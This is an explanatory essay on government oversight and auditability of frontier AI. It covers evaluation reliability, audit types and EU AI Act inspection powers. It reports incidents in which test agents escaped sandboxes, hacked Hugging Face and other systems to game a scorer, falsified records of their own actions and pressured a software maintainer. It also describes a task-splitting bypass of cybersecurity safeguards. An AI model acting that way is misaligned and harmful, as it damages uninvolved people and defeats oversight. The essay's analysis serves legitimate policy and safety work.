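# Government oversight of AI systems and the regulation of model auditability

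## What auditing an AI system means

Government oversight of AI systems covers the laws, agencies and inspections through which public bodies try to keep AI development safe. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that train them. These companies are called "developers" in US law and "providers" in EU law. A developer knows far more about its model than outsiders do, and it publishes safety claims that they usually cannot check. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider with suitable access can check such claims. Rules on auditability would require developers to keep the records and grant the access needed for these checks.

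### How a frontier model is made and what records remain

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Each correction to its predictions adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. The developer saves copies along the way, known as checkpoints or snapshots, and often keeps variants for special purposes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report issued in September with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes one such variant, a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Testers use versions like this to find out what a model could do for someone who had got past its refusals.

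These stages produce many records, most of which never leave the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly forty kinds of evidence that a developer could show an auditor. Training produces checkpoints and logs of each run and the computing power it used. Testing records include the prompts, the scoring rules and logs of the model's answers. At release, the developer adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not normally see) and filters that screen requests and answers, all with settings that someone chose. Approval emails, decision logs and board minutes show who agreed to the release and what they knew.

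A developer's staff may use a model before its public release, or use one that is never released, sometimes through internal tools with broader permissions than the product on sale. The evidence of that use is in system logs and incident reports.

### One claim and the words for checking it

Suppose a developer announces that its new model refuses 99% of dangerous biology requests. To get that number, the company sent the model a set of prompts and graded its answers. Tests of what a model can do or how it behaves are called evaluations. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, in this case that the test took place as described and produced the 99% result.

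An audit is an independent examination that verifies a developer's claims and judges its systems and practices against a stated standard. It may use evaluations, but it covers more. If an evaluation produces a score of 99%, for example, the auditor must still judge whether that is good enough, using a standard drawn from the law, industry practice or the company's own policy.

The 99% result is reproducible if someone else, using the same model, inputs and procedure, would get it again within a stated tolerance. The tolerance is needed because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. A reproducible result can still be wrong, since a grader that misjudges a certain kind of answer will do so every time. A claim can also be auditable without being reproducible. If the developer has retired the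 model but kept the logs, an auditor can't rerun the test but can still read what happened.

An outsider would need details of the test to check the 99% figure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) lists 28 items that a developer should disclose about a chemical or biological test. The checklist is meant for tests of capability, but much of it also applies to tests of refusals.

- Which version of the weights did the developer test? A score for a snapshot from the middle of post-training is no evidence about the one that customers got.
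- Which instructions and filters were on? Anthropic put harmful requests to one model in two settings. Through the programming interface (API), without a system prompt, 94.67% of the responses were harmless. In the claude.ai app, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, 99.53% were. Counted as failures, that is 5.33% against 0.47%, an elevenfold difference with identical weights. (The requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, so neither number is a biology score, and both leave out further safeguards that the company applies in production.)
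- Which prompts, and how many? Blunt requests that any model would recognize push a refusal rate up; innocent textbook questions drag it down. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread ten prompts that an earlier study had counted as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two prompts that broke no rule. The number matters too. One failure in 100 prompts is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere between about 0.03% and 5.4%, whereas 100 failures in 10,000 pin it down to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%.
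- Who or what graded the answers? Often it is another model. If the grader catches only half of the harmful answers, a model that in truth complies with 2% of the requests scores 99%. If the grader is too strict and flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never complies scores 99% as well.
- How many attempts did each prompt get?
- What did the developer leave out? Earlier runs may have gone worse, or the test may have covered single questions and no long conversations. Anthropic did report on long conversations: without a system prompt, the new model handled those about biological weapons less well than its predecessor, which nobody could have guessed from the headline rates.

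The number of attempts can turn a reassuring score into an alarming one. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a test in which experimenters collected 392 answers to every prompt. If each try has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who tries 392 times has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of getting at least one.

But the same 99% could also describe a model that always refuses 99 prompts out of 100 and always answers the hundredth. Repeating a refused prompt doesn't help a user of this model, and the danger is that someone will find the prompt it answers. Both models have the same average, so telling them apart requires results for each prompt over many tries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns for this reason that tests with few samples are noisy and can give a false sense of security. Scale also matters, since a 1% failure rate over a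 million dangerous requests means 10,000 harmful answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. They try to forecast such failures from the most failure-prone queries in a smaller test.

A developer could publish all of these details, and much of the list would be harmless, but a public file of dangerous biology prompts and the answers that slipped through would be a hazard. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers withhold such material from the public, show it to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that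 several developers already share many details of their tests with such outside bodies. The public then has to rely on the third party's statement, so it matters a great deal who that party is and what it was shown.

### The model, the product and the company

Even if an auditor sees everything on the list and confirms the 99%, the finding covers only the model. *Auditing large language models* (2023), an early blueprint for the field, proposed separate audits for the model, the applications people build on it, and the company that develops it. It argued that these audits give effective assurance only when somebody coordinates them.

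A model and a product built on it can carry different risks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block high-risk biology tasks, and Anthropic relaxes some of these in Mythos for vetted life scientists. A refusal rate measured on the weights alone therefore doesn't establish the risk of either product. A product can be safer than its underlying model because filters can stop requests the model would have answered. It can also be less safe, and an earlier audit score may no longer apply once someone loosens a filter or connects a new tool.

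Users can also break a dangerous task into pieces. Outside testers used this method against Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and, in four sessions, produced a working exploit for a publicly known flaw. They split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and left the critical steps to a weaker model. Anthropic stresses that this took a lot of manual work and that the safeguards blocked requests that stated the real aim. That is reassuring, but it also means that a count of refusals would not have revealed the problem.

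An audit also has to cover the company, because our developer's 99% applies only to the model it sells. The company may also have a helpful-only version on its servers, a research model with no filters yet, and a custom variant for one large customer. If thieves copy the weights, they can run the model without the filters. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already lost AI research secrets to theft. They call it an "abstraction error" to treat one part, such as a well-behaved model, as enough to judge the whole. A model with worrying tendencies can also be low-risk inside strong controls, and a careful company can still release a model with a flaw that nobody found.

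*Auditing large language models* argues that auditors should look at both models and products, because some risks are visible only in a particular application, while others, such as those that come from the training data, are easier to deal with at the source. It rejects as a false dichotomy the objection that auditors should look only at products because harm happens in use. That seems right, and it explains why Brundage and colleagues treat the company as a whole as the most important level, though also the most demanding. Their survey found that outside assessments at the end of 2025 still dealt mostly with technical systems, often just models, and paid little attention to how companies make decisions.

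### Who checks, and against what

An audit regime has three parties. The developer makes the claims and holds the evidence. The auditor examines the evidence and gives an opinion. A public authority sets the rules, receives the findings and can act on them. An Illinois law enacted in 2026 follows this arrangement. It will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the report to a state agency and the attorney general. The law firm Cooley says this requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028. The roles can also merge, as when a government institute does the testing itself.

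Whoever the auditor is, there are two different questions to put. Many developers have a safety framework, a written policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models; twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Imagine that our developer's framework forbids release unless the model refuses 99% of a set of dangerous biology requests. A compliance audit asks whether the developer followed the law or its own framework: did it run the test on the version it released, and did the result come in before the launch? An adequacy assessment asks whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework says. (Homewood and colleagues draw the same line, though they prefer "review" to "audit" where the company has bound itself voluntarily.)

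The answers to these questions can differ. For a model that knows little biology, a 99% success rate may be higher than necessary. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, so one failure in a hundred is much more serious for a model that capable. A developer could also comply fully with a framework whose requirements are too weak, or have excellent safeguards despite missing a deadline in its own rules.

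Compliance is easier to assess than adequacy because the auditor can compare the facts with a text. But confirming that a company kept its promises is of little use if it promised almost nothing. *Auditing large language models* concluded in 2023 that compliance audits alone were unlikely to give enough assurance, partly because standards for language models did not yet exist. Without an agreed standard, adequacy is also hard to assess, because auditors must rely on their own judgment, and two competent auditors may disagree about the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess both compliance and adequacy, and to state how much confidence their conclusions deserve on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels. The Illinois audit is a compliance audit, in which the auditor determines whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, which requires the developer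 to follow its own published framework.

People who accept these distinctions still disagree about who should do the checking and whether the law should require it. Some want public authorities to inspect developers directly, with legal powers to demand access. Others would make developers hire private auditors and leave the state to set standards and supervise the auditors, much as it does with company accounts. Advocates of light regulation oppose both mandates because they expect them to slow innovation and market growth. They would rely on narrower duties and voluntary testing instead.

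## The safety case for public oversight

The case for public oversight of AI development rests on four premises. Failures of frontier models can badly harm people who never agreed to the risk. Outsiders cannot see how large that risk is. Competition and commercial interest make the developers' own assessments unreliable. And only a public authority can force an unwilling company to disclose what it knows, or stop it from doing something dangerous. If all four are true, public bodies should oversee how companies develop these models, including those they use only internally.

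Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave an early version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They described three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep people from misusing a released model, and models spread quickly once they exist. They called self-regulation an important first step, but thought governments would have to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licenses. Anderljung and Brundage worked on both that paper and the newer proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*. The 2023 argument was based largely on what models might one day do, but by the end of 2026 there were real incidents to cite as evidence.

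### Harm to people outside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no access to the internet, and it left off the safeguards that protect its public products. The models worked as agents, meaning that each copy pursued its task over many steps with software tools. Some of the tasks were impossible, though OpenAI hadn't intended that. Agents that got stuck found flaws in a shared service for downloading software packages, and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). (METR is an independent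 nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.)

The agents were trying to learn how to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that most of them already had the right answer and were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't contain. In the attempt, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized but went ahead, while a few refused to take part.

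In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security vendor's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

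Government testers had a similar failure. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, was running cybersecurity exercises with internet access deliberately switched on. The institute's technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, records 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm.

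None of these companies, programmers and users had agreed to take part in a test, so there is good evidence that they were affected without their consent. The evidence of severe harm is weaker, because the known damage is what an ordinary computer break-in might cause and nobody is known to have suffered physical harm.

A skeptic can also argue that these incidents were laboratory accidents. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models did and reasoned, and found no other case of similar severity. On this view, the remedy is better sandboxes, which the companies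 have good reason to build, and a regulator would add little.

But developers routinely run these tests with safeguards off, so the same conditions recur with every new model. The damage was also small mainly because the agents had a small goal. An attacker who wanted to destroy data or hold it for ransom could have used the same access. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. The models may also have behaved badly for reasons other than believing that the targets were part of a game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies.

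It is less clear how much this bears on far larger risks, such as a model permanently escaping human control. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents that Claude had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight, but METR found that the OpenAI agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. The attack ended after a few days and can't confirm that forecast.

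Still, the premise is only that failures can do serious harm, and waiting for proof carries its own risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that the United States made approval of new medicines compulsory only after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. The incidents make it reasonable to treat severe harm as a real possibility, but they don't show how likely it is.

### What outsiders can see

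To oversee AI systems, a legislator would need information that mostly only the companies hold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives an idea of how little they disclose. In its summer edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic scored highest with 2.66 out of 4.3, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

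The exact ranking deserves some caution because the institute is an advocacy organization. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The limitations the institute acknowledges are more revealing. It could not verify individual company claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It also could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Only five of the nine companies returned the questionnaire. A company may therefore get a bad grade because it is secretive rather than unsafe, or a decent grade partly because its paperwork is good.

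Some people inside the companies, who know more about the models than outsiders do, are alarmed. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

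"Many employees" is vague, and employees can overestimate or underestimate a risk. But the public and legislators cannot check whether the employees are right. The models are not on sale, so outsiders cannot even test them as customers.

An obvious objection to public oversight is that AI companies already disclose a great deal. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the July attack, and on the same day the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic released the whole transcript of the PyPI incident. One could ask for more such disclosure without involving the state. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew roughly that lesson from the attack on his company. In a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face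 breach caused by one of its models* (2026), he said that AI safety would not come from any single company working in secret, and called for open collaboration and broad access to AI for defenders.

These disclosures are valuable, but all of them came after the harm, and the companies decided what to include. The first accounts were also flawed. In July, Anthropic described three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation. Anthropic now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased toward the convenient conclusion, and that the company should not have made strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

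Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January 2026. The company's first search of its records missed the relevant transcripts, and staff found them in August while assembling material to share with METR. For about seven months, even the company did not know that its model had broken into other people's systems, and it found out because it was preparing to share material with an outsider. This supports the case for outside review but also complicates it, because part of the problem is that nobody, including insiders, can see the risk, and an auditor with full access to the records can still miss what the developer missed.

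### Companies as judges of their own safety

A developer that assesses its own model also decides when it can start earning money from that model. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest. It can lead managers to press safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. A company that spends more on safety may also lose ground to a rival that makes the same safety claims but spends less.

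The clearest evidence for public oversight is the companies' retreat from their promises to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some now make the decision depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if other leading companies in several countries do the same under verifiable terms. A cynical reading is that these conditions will never be met. Even on a charitable reading, the companies are saying that competition keeps them from being careful alone, which is very nearly the premise of the case for public oversight.

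The developer also writes the rules that it applies. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, according to the institute. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke SB 53, the California AI safety law that took effect in January. OpenAI disputes this and says that a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify ambiguous language in its own safety framework, Fortune (2026) reported. That may well be true, but the company still wrote the framework, is subject to it and interprets it. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

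Employees could in principle correct a company's self-assessment. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cites a "breach of trust" and says an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It denies that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

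The case shows how fragile this channel is. If evidence of danger reaches outsiders only through people whose employer decides what they may share, disclosure depends on the employer's goodwill, even when everyone acts in good faith. The case should not count as proof that OpenAI silences critics. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, companies need rules on confidential information, and safety researchers can break those rules like anyone else.

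Internal controls have also had gaps. In October, METR reported that the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents had weaknesses that an agent could have exploited to avoid monitoring. METR has also criticized Anthropic's assessment of the risks from its own models.

However, developers have strong reasons of their own to avoid disasters, and they sometimes make considerable sacrifices to do so. After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and alignment (the work of making models behave as intended). In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Anthropic corrected its July account even though the correction made its models look worse. Both companies' actions show that they cared about more than their next release.

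This is a fair point, and it rules out the crude version of the premise, in which companies lie. But an outsider can't tell in advance which commitments companies will keep under pressure from a competitor, because the pledges to pause also looked sincere and seemed to demand a real sacrifice when the companies made them.

Some errors in self-assessment have nothing to do with money. Anthropic's testing before release gave no warning of misalignment as serious as the PyPI incident, because nobody had tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. An independent auditor using the same methods would probably have missed it too. Independence justifies an outside check because it removes a motive for overlooking problems, but the check can still fail if nobody has invented the right test.

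### Compulsion and the power to stop

The METR investigation is the best example of how much of this checking outsiders can do by agreement with the companies. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand transcripts. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps.

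OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, kept its own response to the incident out of scope and could redact non-public information. METR says that, apart from exceptions it specifies, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It adds in a footnote that it was aware it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern affected judgment calls in the drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its findings and deserves credit for disclosing this influence, but an investigator who depends on companies for future invitations has a reason to be tactful.

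OpenAI was willing, but the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no safety framework. xAI, which had answered all of the institute's earlier questionnaires, did not answer this one. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to log incidents like the one involving Hugging Face and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, but companies can ignore the request.

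Getting a company to stop an activity voluntarily is harder still. On June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the software service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped, and the agents carried on until the service broke down on July 4. OpenAI then took the service offline, repaired it, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. In hindsight, letting the test continue was a bad decision, and the people who made it worked for the company running the test.

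However, the word "only" in the premise is too strong. Courts can order a company to hand over documents or stop an activity, liability and insurance put pressure on developers even without a specialized regulator, and large customers can refuse to buy. These methods work best when there is a plaintiff, an insurance policy or a contract, and a model unknown outside the company may have none of them. Courts and the laws they apply are also forms of public authority, so the dispute is between oversight in advance and remedies afterwards.

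Governments can already stop an AI model quickly without any audit regime. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. It is less clear whether the department had enough information to use that power well. An authority that can halt a release but can't inspect the evidence may stop a safe model or allow a dangerous one.

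Doubts about the competence of governments are harder to answer. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep pace with the technology, and they want private auditors to do most of the work under public supervision. AISI is one of the most capable public testers, but its precautions failed in the same month as OpenAI's. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed only when data began to leave its systems in unusual ways. Governments also have their own interests. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A national authority also has little power over a developer abroad.

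These objections are reasons not to give every task to a government agency, but only a government can compel a company to submit to an audit. A private auditor can have more expertise than an official but still has to leave when the company asks. Foreign developers remain a gap, because a national law can reach them only if they do business in the country.

### Models that never leave the company

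The July attack also shows why advocates want oversight to begin before release. The model behind it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, and one of Anthropic's four incidents also involved an internal research model. A law that applied only to products on the market would have covered neither. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal use. OpenAI's disclosure showed that outsiders finished some tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. This gap will grow if developers respond to the worries Axios described by keeping their strongest models in-house.

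Oversight at this stage is more intrusive because companies run large numbers of experiments, most of them harmless, and the details are among their most valuable secrets. Requiring an official to approve each experiment would halt research. But a rule can apply only to models at or above a certain level of capability. Since the attack, OpenAI has required automated monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) and all evaluations that involve tools. If a company can set such a threshold for its own staff, a regulator can probably set one too, although it would have to keep updating it.

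### Does the argument lead to auditability?

The premises so far support some form of oversight, but not a requirement that developers make themselves auditable. A legislature worried about escaping agents could instead require companies to disconnect their test environments from the internet and fine those that don't.

But both companies thought they were already following this simpler rule. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. Either company could have signed a false declaration of compliance in good faith. To discover the error, someone would have had to examine the system or read the logs, and reading the logs requires that they exist and that the reader has a right to see them.

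A duty to report incidents, such as the one already in California's SB 53, has a related weakness, because a company can report only what it has discovered. Anthropic could not have reported its January incident in February because it had not yet discovered it. The step from oversight to auditability therefore depends mainly on the claim that outsiders cannot see the risk, and the conflict of interest explains why the auditor should not be the developer's employee. Someone who thinks that ordinary disclosure already reveals enough can accept that frontier models are dangerous and still reject mandatory access.

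The argument gives less support to any particular audit schedule. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of tests that began on July 8, and it was largely over by July 13. An annual auditor would have arrived months too late, or come in June and found nothing alarming. This evidence much more strongly supports keeping detailed records at all times and giving outsiders access at short notice.

Even that outsider would have to review an enormous amount of material. Anthropic used Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts that its search flagged. METR had to delegate much of its analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

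Access alone also doesn't stop anything. OpenAI's responders in June could see the message board, but they let the test continue. To stop it, an outsider with the same logs would have needed a standard under which such behavior was unacceptable, and either the authority to halt the test or a quick way to reach someone who had it. The four premises don't settle whether that outsider should be a government inspector or a private auditor.

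## Inspection by public authorities

Sending a government official is the most direct way to get an outsider who can read an AI developer's records, apply a standard and halt a test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps resident inspectors at operating nuclear power plants, and bank examiners can read a bank's internal files without its consent. Supporters of similar inspection for AI developers argue that officials don't depend on the company for fees or future access. Governments also hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, which helps them judge how much a model's answers would assist an attacker.

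The European Union has gone furthest toward inspection by public authorities. On August 2, 2026, its executive, the European Commission, gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission's AI Office does this work. British and American government testers still depend largely on developers' consent, although several bills in Congress would change that in the United States.

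### What EU law requires before anyone inspects

Article 53 of the AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests showed, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must also inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Many open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.)

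Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market then generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

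Nothing here requires an official to approve a model before its release. People often assume that the EU at least has outsiders check the AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. For most of the uses on the Act's list, this is wrong. Under Article 43, the provider assesses its own system through a procedure called internal control, with no outside body involved. Remote identification by face and some other biometric uses can require an outside assessor, but a provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may choose internal control there too. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the rules for those products, which often do involve one. (The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.)

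For general-purpose models, most of the outside checking before release comes from the Code of Practice, which providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that non-signatories can expect more requests for information.

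The Code's chapter on safety and security commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. A developer can skip the outside test only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through this process, or if the developer made an early and genuine search and found nobody qualified. After release, signatories must also give several outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find.

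These terms are stricter than any the companies had jointly promised before. But the developer chooses the evaluators, whereas in an official inspection the Commission does. The second exception could also matter a great deal, because few people are qualified to test frontier models.

### From a letter to a recall

In the European Commission FAQ *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and says this would not change in August. The formal powers are for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

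The mildest of these powers is the request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's official text, lets the Commission request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

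The second power lets the AI Office test the model itself. Under *Article 92*, also in the European Commission's text, it may do so when the documents it obtained are insufficient to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It can then demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

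Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding instead of taking further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behavior.

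A recall would work well for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can cut off European customers, but it would have little effect on a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The same maximum applies to ignoring a request for information or refusing access as to breaking the substantive rules, so a developer can't lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence. Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for ignoring requests or refusing access, which contradicts Article 101.

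### What inspectors can demand

Article 92 is short and leaves open what "access" means in practice. The European Commission adopted detailed rules on this in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) on July 20, and they entered into force on August 10.

A decision requiring access must specify the conditions, the time limit, and the technical means, tools and components that the provider has to make available. It may also set minimum speeds. Speed matters because an evaluation can require many thousands of model runs, and a provider could formally comply while making the connection too slow to use. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

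The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can extend to every level of access that the company's own employees have. To check the 99% refusal rate discussed earlier, an inspector with this access could rerun the test on the exact weights that customers use, with the filters on and then off.

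The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that record what the inspectors do, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This stops the provider from learning the test questions and training its next model to pass. But providers also use logs to detect theft of their model weights, so switching them off would make it harder to spot a thief who got hold of an inspector's credentials.

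Outside experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can choose them through an open call, which may produce a standing list for later cases, appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, or use public procurement. To judge whether candidates are independent, it must consider whether they share ownership, management, staff or resources with any provider, whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and whether the Commission has appointed them before. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and maintain adequate security.

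The regulation makes an expert's past contracts a factor to weigh but doesn't automatically disqualify anyone for them. A strict ban would have been simpler but might have left almost nobody to appoint, because people who know how to test frontier models have often learned it by working for the companies that make them. As a result, the Commission could appoint someone who was working for a developer a few months earlier. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the objection ends the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

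Most of the developer's other safeguards apply once the Commission is considering a fine:

- The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.
- The company can see the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts whom it names in advance can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but may not share the contents with the company. Internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel stay closed.
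- The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

A company has no comparable right to reply before a decision that demands access, though the AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue first. This seems a reasonable balance, since months of argument would often delay an inspection until it was too late, and the company can still challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

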